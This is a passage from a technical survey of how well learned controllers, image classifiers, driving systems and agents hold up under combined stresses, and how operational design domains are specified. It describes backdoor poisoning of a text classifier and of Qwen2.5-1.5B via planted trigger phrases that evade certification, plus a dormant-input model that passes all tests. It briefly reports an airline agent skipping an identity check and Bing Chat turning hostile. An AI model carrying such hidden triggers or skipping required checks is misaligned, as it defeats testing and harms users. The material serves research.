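Learning can lead to the same fragile designs. Venkataraman and Seiler applied a simple form of reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and reward, to a digital version of Doyle's example. The learned controller's objective value was only 8.3% above the minimum, but it tolerated gains only between 0.963 and 1.011 times the design value. The controller was linear and had just four adjustable numbers, so its fragility came from the objective rather than from complexity.

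In this example, training with stronger random disturbances made the margins smaller. Such disturbances push the machine from outside and don't change how it responds to commands, as a gain error does. Venkataraman and Seiler therefore varied the actuator's gain at random during training, by up to 40%. This increased the disk margin but also raised the control cost.

The guarantees for linear systems are harder to transfer to neural network controllers. In a linear system, doubling a deviation doubles the response, so stability near the target implies stability everywhere. With a neural network controller, this proportionality can fail because the network's response can change in strength from one state to another, and because a real motor has a maximum force. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes gain and delay margins as difficult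 to calculate for nonlinear systems and impossible to calculate without a model, so it estimates them by experiment.

*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) presents a method for training such controllers with a guaranteed disk margin. After each learning step, the method checks whether it can prove the required margin. If it cannot, it replaces the controller with a nearby one for which it can. In simulated tests on a cart carrying a flexible rod, the required margin allowed gain changes of about 40% or a phase lag of 20 degrees.

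| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Approximate reward (maximum 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks without a margin requirement | none | 3,000 |
| Neural network with a margin requirement | 0.353 | 2,250 |
| Linear controller with the same requirement | 0.353 | 1,500 |

Requiring the guarantee reduced the reward by about a quarter, but the network still performed much better than a linear controller with the same guarantee. The proof used a model with a rigid rod, while the simulation used a flexible one, so the proof covers the simulated cart only if the difference between the two models fits within the disk margin. The unconstrained networks had no guarantee, but the comparison does not show how fragile they were.

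When a motor's force is limited, a margin holds only within a region of states. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) study a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. They prove stability for every gain between 0.75 and 1.25 times the design value, but only for starting angles and speeds inside a certified region. At the lowest gain, the motor can supply at most 0.56 N·m, while gravity exerts 0.74 N·m on a horizontal pendulum, so no controller could hold it there. An older proof method certified a region with an area of 0.8 on a chart of angle against speed. A newer method certified 6.0 for the same controller, and further training raised this to 8.1, so most of the improvement came from the change in proof method.

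Both studies perturb a single actuator. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the satellite problem with a simulated spacecraft that docks using thrust in two directions. A linear regulator and a neural network control it together, and the gain in each direction can independently be wrong by up to 5%. Wang and colleagues prove that the effects of thrust disturbances stay bounded for every combination of these errors. The most detailed analysis gives a bound of 1.15 on how strongly disturbances affect the spacecraft's motion. The new method gives 1.23, and an analysis that describes the network only by the most its output can change for a given change in input gives 1.79 at best. In separate tests on an ordinary laptop, the detailed analysis ran out of memory once networks had 80 layers, while versions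 of the new method handled 5,000. The proof shows that the docking system tolerates joint errors of up to 5%, but not how much larger the errors could be.

Without such built-in guarantees, a high reward is weak evidence of stability. *React to Surprises (2025)* reports that ordinary networks did not reliably learn to stabilise its test system. Some networks with memory achieved good rewards but became unstable when run longer than the training trials.

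All these controllers act on a few measured quantities, such as angle and speed, in systems whose equations the researchers know. An engineer assessing a camera-based detector or a language model has no comparable equation to check for a term like δ₁δ₂, and has to look for interactions by experiment.

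## Whether separately good properties give a margin: experiments on learned systems

Researchers have tested whether the properties of trained models improve together, whether a model that withstands each stress alone also withstands several at once, and whether a better component makes a better system.

### Five metrics on more than 500 models

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 500 image classifiers on three tasks: naming animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and recognising breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Some test images came from new camera sites, later years or a different hospital. Each classifier received five scores between 0 and 1.

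| Metric | How the score works |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Share of correct answers on new images like the training images |
| Robustness to shift | Accuracy on shifted images divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Robustness to attack | Accuracy on deliberately altered images divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration | 1 minus twice the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | How well the model's outputs separate images of the right kind from others |

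The combined score is the plain average of the five metrics. To see how the metrics relate, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training method, subtracted each group's average from its models' scores, and calculated how much of the variation in one metric could be explained by another. For most pairs, it was less than 20%. But robustness to shift and calibration rose together on all three tasks, and more accurate models tended to be slightly less robust to attack.

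Several training changes each improved only one metric. Adversarial training was the only method that consistently made models more robust to attack, but on the species task it lowered both ordinary accuracy and robustness to shift. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant to correct its confidence, usually improved calibration. It cannot affect accuracy because it never changes which answer scores highest.

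A few methods improved most of the metrics. Combining several models raised the best combined score by 0.12 on average. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a large, general image collection before developers adapt it to the task, raised the score by about 0.08 on average and by more than 0.1 on the species task. In its summary for CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the work, the team reports a gain of over 10% from pre-training, with a small loss in ordinary accuracy.

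The team also warns in that summary that properties nobody measured, including real-world performance, might not improve when the measured ones do. They attribute the weak links between properties to underspecification, which means that a network has so many adjustable numbers that many different settings fit the training data equally well. Two pedestrian detectors with the same accuracy and calibration could therefore perform very differently in drizzle, and a developer who never tests them in drizzle can't tell which is better.

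The warning seems right, but the low correlations make the metrics look more independent than they are. If one metric explains 20% of the variation in another, the correlation between them is about 0.45, which is far from zero. Subtracting each group's average also removes the gains that pre-training brings to several metrics at once. The calculation therefore tests only whether, among models trained by similar methods, those that do better on one metric also do better on the others.

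Later studies found similar gaps between properties. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a benchmark of 14 kinds of image corruption, in which the accuracy of visual question-answering models was only weakly related to their robustness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine properties of 326 published image classifiers and compared models that differed mainly in their training. The table gives robustness as a share of ordinary accuracy, as in the Stanford study.

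| Training change | Accuracy | Robustness to attack | Robustness to corruption | Robustness to other image styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Long training with a modern recipe ("A1") | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| Joint training on images and text | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
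| Pre-training without labels, then fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |

The A1 recipe is the clearest warning against checking only some properties. It improved accuracy, robustness to attack and calibration, but accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur or compression fell from roughly 40% to 5%. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe fits the training images too closely. Pre-training without labels again improved most properties, but not calibration.

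### Several stresses at once

Most of these scores come from tests that apply one stress at a time. A lane detector may work with fog alone or motion blur alone but fail when both are present. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tested combinations of stresses on five models, including a detector for driving scenes and a traffic sign classifier. For each model, it ran all 1,296 combinations of four perturbations, such as blur, brightness and contrast, each at six levels from none to severe. As the number of simultaneous perturbations grew, accuracy fell and varied more between combinations.

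If perturbations acted independently, an engineer could predict a model's accuracy under several of them by multiplying its accuracies under each. A model that scores 90% under one perturbation, 80% under a second and 70% under a third would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. Arif and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether this rule holds for a given model. The rule needs a correction for imperfect models, because it counts their ordinary errors more than once. The driving detector scored 82.2% on unaltered images, so the rule would predict 67.6% under two perturbations even if neither lowered its accuracy. Dividing that product by the accuracy on unaltered images removes the error.

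When perturbations do interact, results for pairs can still help predict the effects of larger combinations. The researchers trained a second model on the results for single perturbations and pairs, then used it to predict accuracy under combinations of three and four. Its error in average accuracy was below 7% overall, and it saved 60% to 80% of the computation. Where all three perturbations were at the middle level or above, the error reached 10.9 percentage points. A detector predicted to clear its requirement by 5 points in that region could therefore fall short of it.

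Many severe combinations matter little because they make the image unrecognisable. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for combinations that damage a model's performance while leaving the input close to the original. The researchers ran all 1,296 combinations on models for images, language and code, and kept those for which no other combination did more damage with less change to the input. These involved one to four perturbations, so a test plan limited to pairs would miss some of them. The researchers' search method had to try between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find them.

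Driving experiments show that a protection can stop working abruptly. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (November 2026) tests UniAD, a model that turns camera images into a planned path. The researchers gave the model wrong information about its position and heading while blurring its images, then let a correction method adapt it during use.

| Error in position and heading, plus motion blur | Path error | Collision rate | Path error with adaptation | Collision rate with adaptation |
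|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m, 0.5° | 1.62 m | 0.85% | 1.14 m | 0.23% |
| 0.5 m, 1° | 1.85 m | 1.22% | 1.19 m | 0.29% |
| 1 m, 2° | 1.68 m | 1.30% | 1.25 m | 0.32% |
| 2 m, 5° | 2.30 m | 1.75% | 2.25 m | 1.43% |
| 4 m, 10° | 4.05 m | 2.68% | 4.06 m | 1.43% |

The published recovery percentages imply a path error of about 0.94 m and a collision rate of about 0.29% without stress. Adaptation brings collisions back to roughly that rate up to the third level. At the fourth level, it recovers only 4% of the lost path accuracy, and collisions are more than four times as frequent as at the third. An engineer who stopped testing at 1 m and 2 degrees would have concluded that the protection was almost complete. UniAD was also a favourable case. Across six driving models at the third level, adaptation recovered an average of 22% of the lost path accuracy and 30% of the increase in collisions.

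Without adaptation, the path error was lower at the third level than at the second, although the collision rate rose at every step. One measure can therefore improve while the car becomes more dangerous, and passing a harsher test does not guarantee passing a milder one.

A dangerous combination of conditions can look easy when the conditions are listed. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which a car approached a stop sign with no cloud, rain or fog, but the sign's contrast, texture and colour had been altered and the sun was low enough to cause severe glare. The car's perception never became reliable, and small changes in the sun's height had large effects.

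Developers can train for combinations if they know which ones to expect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training on images of house numbers that were both dark and low in contrast. The researchers learned to imitate each change separately, then applied one after the other. The resulting classifiers were almost 25% more robust than the baselines on images with both problems, though this result concerns only one pair of changes.

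### Better components and worse systems

Engineers can improve a component without changing the system's margin in its worst condition. If they gave the braking car another 40 m of detection range in daylight, the plain average of its four margins would rise from about +13 m to +33 m, but the margin on a wet night would still be −15 m.

A better component can even make the system worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as one where a component scores better on its own test, but at least one component that uses its output scores worse, even after retraining on the new input.

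They demonstrated the effect with a system that detects cars and pedestrians using two side-by-side cameras. One network estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images. The system converts disparity into distance and passes the result to separate detectors. A new version of the disparity network reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21 pixels. The table gives the average precision of two types of detector, after retraining, on a standard set of driving images.

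| Detector | With old disparity network | With new disparity network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

Geometry explains the result for cars. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 m away has a disparity of 40 pixels and one 80 m away has a disparity of 5. An estimate that is one pixel too small puts the near object about 0.3 m too far away and the distant one 20 m too far away. The old network was trained to minimise errors in metres, which gave more weight to distant points. The new one was trained to minimise errors in pixels, which made it better within 20 m but worse beyond. Most cars in the images were relatively far away.

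The pedestrian result needs a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 m, where the new network was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier images of distant pedestrians had confused the detectors during training. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new network raised both scores, from 30.5 to 34.2 for Point-RCNN and from 44.1 to 46.1 for Frustum PointNet. For Point-RCNN, however, the new network and new training together only brought the score back to roughly the original 34.4.

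Errors that cancel each other create a further risk, because correcting only one can make the result worse. Suppose a car overestimates both the distance to an obstacle and its closing speed by 10%. If the obstacle is 40 m away and approaching at 20 m/s, the car divides 44 by 22 and correctly expects a collision in 2 s. After an update that corrects only the speed, the car divides 44 by 20, expects 2.2 s, and may brake too late. Retraining could remove a constant error like this one. Wu and colleagues also construct a case that retraining cannot repair, in which one of two components improves by matching the other's predictions exactly. The component that receives both outputs then loses the information that their disagreements provided.

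These experiments cover one system, and Wu and colleagues note that better components often do improve the components that depend on them. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a close parallel, a detector of faked medical images that improves itself in rounds by proposing and testing changes. In one run, it accepted a batch of seven changes, each safe individually. Like the satellite's two small actuator errors, the changes caused a failure in combination, reversing the balance between the detector's two kinds of error so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of self-improvement did not correct this imbalance.

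### The competence envelope

A model can also pass every test of its answers because no test activates the part that will fail. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove that this can happen. They also define a model's competence envelope as the set of operating conditions in which guarantees hold for both its answers and the reasons behind them.

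For each input, the model gives a set of possible labels, sized to include the correct one 90% of the time. The guarantee for answers fails if the actual share, called coverage, falls below 88%. The guarantee for reasons limits the difference, S, between the model's profile of reliance on each input feature and a reference profile. S is 0 if the two profiles have the same proportions, and the guarantee fails if S exceeds 0.20.

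The boundary of the envelope lies where the first guarantee fails. In a direction u of increasing stress, let t_C(u) be the stress at which coverage fails and t_F(u) the stress at which the reasons become unstable. Then

boundary(u) = min(t_C(u), t_F(u)).

This assumes that both guarantees weaken steadily as stress increases. The direction u can combine several stresses, but engineers still have to measure the values for a combination, because the formula does not show how to calculate them from the values for each stress alone.

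In one experiment, researchers trained a simple text classifier on Telegram messages from January 2026 to predict which messages people would forward most. They varied the number of training messages and tested the classifier on later months, as the topics changed.

| Test month | Training messages | Coverage | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 300 | 90.6% | 0.33 | reasons fail |
| January | 4,000 | 95.3% | 0.13 | inside the envelope |
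| February | 4,000 | 89.1% | 0.13 | inside the envelope |
| May | 300 | 84.3% | 0.33 | both fail |
| May | 4,000 | 81.0% | 0.13 | coverage fails |

Only four of the 25 combinations of month and training size met both limits. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that neither guarantee can replace the other, since coverage falls in later months and scarce data changes the reasons. But this separation is partly due to the design, because the classifier's weights do not change after January and S must therefore be the same in every month.

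The same data show a clearer conflict between properties. In May, the classifier trained on 4,000 messages was more accurate than the one trained on 300, at 66% against 61%. But it was also confidently wrong more often, in 10.3% of cases against 2.9%, which made its mistakes harder to notice.

Shakhovska and colleagues also combined scarce training data with wrong labels. The last column shows the error rate an engineer would predict by adding the two separate increases.

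| Data | Neither stress | Few examples | 30% wrong labels | Both | Predicted by addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram messages | 20.9% | 29.8% | 32.9% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| Reddit posts | 24.4% | 34.1% | 36.6% | 44.4% | 46.3% |
| Breast tumours | 5.7% | 11.1% | 21.7% | 30.9% | 27.1% |

The combined effect of the stresses was close to the sum of their separate effects, with no statistically significant sign of amplification. This is evidence against assuming that stresses always do more harm in combination than their separate effects would suggest. Both stresses affect training, though, so the result may not apply to stresses met in operation, such as rain and darkness on the road. Even when errors only add up, the envelope can shrink quickly, because one stress may break the first guarantee and another the second.

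### Two models that pass the same tests

The theorem rests on a dormant input, one that is zero in all the test data. Take a reliable model with score s(x), and build a second model with

s′(x) = s(x) + W·v(x),

where v is the dormant input and W is a large weight. During testing v is always zero, so the two models give identical answers with identical confidence. They match on accuracy, calibration, coverage and any other measure calculated from the inputs, the correct labels and the answers. If v later becomes 1, the second model's score jumps by W.

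In a car, v might be a warning signal from a sensor that never failed during testing. Shakhovska and colleagues used W = 8 in a model where a change of that size multiplies the odds of an answer by almost 3,000, which raises a probability of 1% to 97%. When they activated the input, the reliable model kept an accuracy of 82% while the other fell to 41%. Inspecting the weights before deployment would have revealed the difference. The result also holds approximately if v varies slightly during testing instead of staying at zero.

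The proof is exact but covers less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such a pair of models can exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues say they do not claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant input. It also applies only to tests in which the input stays dormant. A single test with the sensor warning switched on could expose the second model without anyone reading its weights. If the tests covered every condition in the operational envelope, two models with identical answers would also behave identically in use, and the difference in their weights would not matter there. The theorem is therefore mainly relevant to conditions that testers leave out.

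Inspecting a model's reasons is not a reliable remedy either. The researchers planted a rare phrase in some of the Telegram training messages to teach the classifier to treat it as a sign of popularity. An attacker who added the phrase to other messages could then fool the classifier 88% of the time, up from 28%. Coverage stayed at 90%, and accuracy on data containing the phrase rose from 73% to 89%. S increased detectably, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed within the limit of 0.20, so the poisoned model would have kept its certificate.

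A phrase planted in the training messages of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, worked in 99% of attacks once it appeared in a fifth of one class of those messages. The inspection of the model's reasons used only clean messages and, like the tests of its answers, missed the phrase. Shakhovska and colleagues present this as a limit of their method. An engineer can read the weight of an unused input directly in a linear model, but the methods available for a large network may, like tests, depend on somebody supplying the right input.

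### Whether general capability lifts everything

The best argument for relying on separate scores is that models that score well on one property tend to score well on others. Across all 326 classifiers, Hesse and colleagues found that most properties improved together, with calibration and model size as the main exceptions. More accurate models were also more robust to attack and to unfamiliar image styles, relied less on the background, and treated different classes more equally. Larger training sets improved nearly every property. If this pattern extends to combined stresses, developers might gain more margin from a generally better model than from improving each property separately.

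This analysis and the Stanford study compare different things, so their results need not conflict. Corso and colleagues removed the average effect of each training method, whereas Hesse and colleagues kept it, along with differences in architecture and training data. A developer can therefore expect several properties to improve when switching to a better pre-trained model, but cannot assume this when choosing among similar models. The general trend also has large exceptions, such as the A1 recipe.

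Properties that improve together may still not be good enough. The model that Hesse and colleagues ranked best overall had an accuracy of 88%, but it answered correctly on only about 18% of attacked images (a score of 0.21 for robustness to attack). Their ranking measures how far a model is above the average of other models, so it is little help in judging how far the model is from what a safe car would need. Rabanser and colleagues also found that in software agents, consistency hardly improved while accuracy kept rising.

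The examples from control theory show that separate margins do not always give a joint one, but trained models might usually behave much better than those examples. Correlations between separate scores cannot show whether they do, because none of the scores measures the joint margin. Researchers could settle this for a given task by testing about 20 complete driving systems, ranging from weak to highly capable. They would set a minimum for each property in advance, measure each system under single stresses, and then test it under combinations of stresses chosen by people who did not help develop it.

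Four stresses at three levels each give 81 combinations. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one combination is below 1%. Each system would need 24,300 runs, and all 20 would need 486,000, which is feasible only in simulation. The researchers should also replace one component at a time with a better version, to see how often this fails to make the whole system safer.

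The key comparison would be among systems that met the minimum on every separate test. If hardly any of them failed under the combinations, and the more capable ones tolerated more combined stress, separate scores would be a reasonable guide to the margin for that task. If the more capable systems still failed in some combinations as often as the weaker ones, developers would have to test combinations directly, however good the separate scores became.

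## Whether the operational envelope can be described

Finding a system's worst-condition margin requires knowing what its operational envelope contains. Even the experiment proposed above for driving systems, which tests four stresses at three levels, requires someone to choose the stresses. Standards bodies and regulators assume that developers can write down the conditions that matter. Some researchers doubt this, especially for software agents.

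### Standards for writing an ODD

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International). The latest edition appears to be from 2021, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) still cites it. That paper also cites ISO 34503, an August 2023 standard for specifying ODDs, and version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a machine-readable format that ASAM released in April 2025.

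They divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the attributes and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the attributes depend on each other. For the braking car, the taxonomy might allow rain, darkness and speeds up to 20 m/s. The ontology would add that the limit on a wet night is 15 m/s. Without that rule, the ODD would include the conditions of the wet-night collision.

In June, the European aviation regulator, EASA (2026), published a third issue of its AI guidance for comment. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present. In September, EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal, so the second issue, from March 2024, is the latest final version. The regulator expects evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants where that domain ends and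 which uses fall outside it.

### An attribute list for automated parking

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows how developers can build a list of operating conditions for a car that parks itself. They start with the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and note which outside conditions each one depends on. They then take a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and use a fault tree to trace it back to measurable conditions. Finally, they divide each condition into ranges.

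| Attribute | Unit | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle lighting | lux | under 50; 50–150 |
| Surrounding light | lux | under 0.0001 (overcast night); to 0.0011 (starlight); to 10.8 (twilight); to 107.5 (very dark day); above (sunlight) |
| Rain | cm per hour | under 0.25; 0.25–0.77; above 0.77 |
| Fog | visibility in m | above 1,610; 805–1,610; 244–805; 60–244; under 60 |
| Snow | visibility in km | above 1; 0.5–1; under 0.5 |
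| Speed | km/h | under 31; 31–60; above 60 |

An inspector could check most of these entries with a light meter and a rain gauge, which is the main argument for writing an ODD this way. But a single range can cover very different scenes. For example, a car park lit by lamps to 50 lux at midnight falls under "very dark day", although its shadows and glare are nothing like those of a dark day.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulation results to adjust the ranges automatically, but the rules they print need checking because two of them can conflict. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule classifies the car as outside its ODD above about 44 km/h, while another classifies it as inside above about 57 km/h if the rain is light enough. A car travelling at 60 km/h can therefore be classified as both inside and outside its ODD.

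### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts may not know in advance how attributes such as wind, visibility and landing speed depend on each other. Christensen and colleagues therefore derive the ODD from records of past operation, using a method that they first released in January 2026 and have since revised. It has seven steps:

1. Sort the records into conditions inside the ODD and conditions known to be outside it, and set some of the inside records aside.
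2. Merge inside records that the recording equipment cannot tell apart, so that common conditions do not count more than rare ones.
3. Place a smooth hump at each remaining record. Its height, αᵢ, is 1 at the record, 0.61 at a distance of one width and 0.14 at two widths.
4. Set the widths from the spacing of the records. For N records, the widest hump is √(ln N) times the typical distance between neighbours, and isolated records get much narrower humps.
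5. Combine the humps into a single score, α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)). A condition one width away from two records scores 1 − 0.39², or 0.85.
6. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, shrink the hump that contributes most to it, and repeat until every such condition scores below a set limit.
7. Use the records set aside in the first step to choose the lowest score that counts as inside, so that the ODD wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of new inside records.

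The same records always give the same ODD, regardless of their order and, with suitable scaling, their units. A regulator could therefore repeat the calculation.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system whose true ODD they knew. They generated a million test conditions for each part and allowed the method to exclude 10% of new records from inside the ODD.

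| | Vertical avoidance | Horizontal avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Records used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test conditions truly inside the ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Accepted conditions that were truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
| Truly inside conditions that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method almost never accepted conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), but it rejected around half of those inside, because the records did not cover large parts of the true ODD. The 10% limit applies only to new conditions that resemble the recorded ones.

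The method also handles gaps in the data. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical records, the smallest convex shape around the remaining records wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in the gap. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was given examples from the gap labelled as outside the envelope. It performed worse on an artificial problem with five attributes and sparse data. At a fixed threshold, the derived and true regions overlapped by at most 3% with the standard hump widths and by up to 59% with narrower ones.

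Christensen and colleagues stress that the result describes where data are dense, not where operation is safe. Suppose the braking car drives at 20 m/s on a thousand wet nights and never meets an obstacle. Its log would put wet nights firmly inside the ODD, although its margin there is −15 m. Rare conditions have the opposite problem. At the threshold for vertical avoidance, 0.9923, an isolated record adds only conditions within about an eighth of its hump's width. This is cautious, but one successful landing in unusual weather then adds almost nothing to the ODD. The researchers want the method to support expert descriptions, not replace them.

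### Combinations and pairwise tests

A short description can cover millions of conditions. The parking list has six attributes, which give 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 combinations. Ten attributes with five levels each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. At five minutes per simulation, as in the search for the hazard boundary, one computer would take about 93 years to run each of these combinations once. Using the 3/n rule to show that each combination has a failure rate below 1% would take 300 times as long.

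Engineers often test every pair of levels instead. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 1,125 pairs of levels to cover. A single test covers 45 of them, and 50 well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all. These tests would reveal the braking car's failure on a wet night, since it requires only rain and darkness. They could easily miss a failure that occurs only when rain, darkness and oncoming headlights coincide.

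| Attributes that must coincide | Combinations of levels | Most that 50 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 100% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 40% |
| 4 | 131,250 | 8% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.0005% |

Covering every set of three levels takes at least 125 tests, and covering every set of four takes at least 625. Both are manageable in simulation, so the size of the envelope would be less of an obstacle if failures rarely depended on more than a few attributes. The combined-perturbation experiments described earlier give some reason for caution, because some of the most damaging combinations involved all four perturbations tested.

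Pairwise testing also suits failures that happen every time their conditions occur. In 50 tests, each pair of levels appears about twice on average. If a pair causes a failure in only one run out of ten, there is an 81% chance that neither run will fail. The tests leave out values between the chosen levels, such as drizzle when the plan includes only dry weather and heavy rain.

The envelope can be described, since ten lines of text define all 9.8 million combinations. But even a complete description may leave the worst-condition margin unknown.

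### Conditions without a name

A more basic objection is that the list may omit whatever makes the learned component fail. A list is sufficient if, once the listed attributes are known, nothing else about a trip would help predict failure.

Suppose a car fails in 1% of its approaches to pedestrians on wet nights. The risk may be the same in every approach, or it may be 45% in the one approach in fifty where the pedestrian's coat blends into reflections on the road and 0.1% in the rest. The overall rate is about 1% either way, so an assessor who records only rain, darkness and speed cannot tell which is true. Once somebody notices the problem with coats, the developers can add it to the list of conditions to record. But a network may also react to a pattern of pixels that doesn't correspond to anything an engineer would think to name.

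It is unclear how often this happens. In the stop-sign experiment described earlier, a low sun and an altered sign caused the trouble, and both can be named in ordinary words.

Quantities that one sensor measures directly are easier to describe. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) suggests dividing a network's input into bands, such as temperatures of 70 to 72 degrees, and collecting failure data for each. A camera image has no single scale to divide this way.

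Monitors can detect unfamiliar inputs without a list of named conditions. Christensen and colleagues decided against learned monitors of this kind because each would need its own training, safety argument and operational design domain (ODD).

### Changes after the list is written

Even a sufficient list can become out of date. A developer who wrote one before electric scooters were common would probably have left them out. Adding an eleventh attribute with five levels to a list of ten creates 250 new pairs of levels to test and raises the number of combinations to about 49 million. Test results from before the change may also be hard to reuse if nobody recorded whether scooters were present.

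Christensen and colleagues have not tested their derived ODD in conditions that differ from those in the records, and they leave controlled updates to future work. EASA recommends asking applicants how they will detect such differences after a system enters service.

Developers can limit the problem by choosing a narrower envelope. A description of a private car park may stay accurate for years because the owner can ban scooters, repaint the markings and keep the lamps working, whereas a taxi company has no such control over a city.

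### Agents without a defined envelope

Rabanser and colleagues consider failure, the operational profile and the operating conditions all undefined for software agents. One of their examples is an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has already given a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no harm results, but someone who guessed a reference could change the booking the same way. A test of the outcome alone would count this as a success.

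The mix of requests an agent receives also varies, so there is no fixed mix over which to average its failure rate. A routine update to a flight database may make it return the price before the departure time and write dates in a new format, without anyone telling the agent's developers.

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring first and formalising later by pointing out that software engineers counted defects and estimated failure rates before they had mature theories of reliability. Nobody has yet classified the ways agents fail, so an envelope written today could easily leave out important attributes. But they accept that safety standards ultimately require formal envelopes, and they want measurement and definition to develop together.

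Others want the envelope described before a system is assessed. Pan and colleagues accept no reliability claim without such a description. Valiaveedu argues that engineers, operators and other stakeholders should together write a profile of all the conditions a system is expected to meet during its life, and then judge the system against it.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The changed data formats and tool faults in Rabanser and colleagues' robustness tests could be listed in an agent's ODD. Developers can also add entries after failures. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts and became hostile in long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length. That limit works like an ODD boundary, although Microsoft set it only after the failures.

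Until the full envelope has been described, developers can publish each score with its test conditions and make no claims beyond them. A buyer would then know, for example, that a consistency score came from 26 airline tasks, and would not apply it to medical records.

### ODDs for general AI systems

In a 2023 paper, reposted in June 2026, Khlaaf proposes extending ODDs from vehicles to AI systems in general. She argues that the risk of a general model is intractable to assess without an operational envelope because the model has too many possible uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general, and by the same logic developers should assess the risk of each intended use of a model separately.

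Her ODD has five categories:

- **Application:** one of 17 fields, such as law, finance or human health.
- **Users and agents:** everyone with a role in the system, including the people whose data it uses and any person who supervises it.
- **Vector:** the route by which harm could arise, such as a sensor, the training data or the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** attributes such as age, disability and language, because harm often falls unequally on different groups.
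- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, including data, money and computing power.

These categories would help an assessor decide where to look for harm, but they are much less precise than the parking list. "Finance" has no unit and no range, and it covers both adding up a restaurant bill and approving a mortgage. An engineer can calculate how much heavier the rain must get before a car leaves its ODD, but nobody has a comparable scale for how much a legal question differs from the ones in a test. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add finer categories, but leaves it to later research to estimate how likely each harm is.

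Restricting what the system can do may achieve more than describing what it might encounter. The bank agent described earlier handles one type of alert for one type of account, and software can block any tool not on the agent's list. The text of the alerts can still vary without limit, but the agent can act on it only with the listed tools.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why safety arguments for autonomous AI systems are more uncertain than those for conventional ones, and propose additions to the existing methods. They claim only that these additions, combined in one framework, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. An ODD that might omit something important is an obvious source of such uncertainty, but an assessor can still use it if they treat it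 as one.

### Evidence from failures in use

Records of failures could settle much of the dispute for a particular product. The developers would have to finalize the list of attributes and levels before release, because it is easy to find a description that fits a failure after it happens. People who had not worked on the system would then record the attributes of every failure and of a random sample of trips without failures. The sample is necessary because ten failures at night mean little if most trips take place at night.

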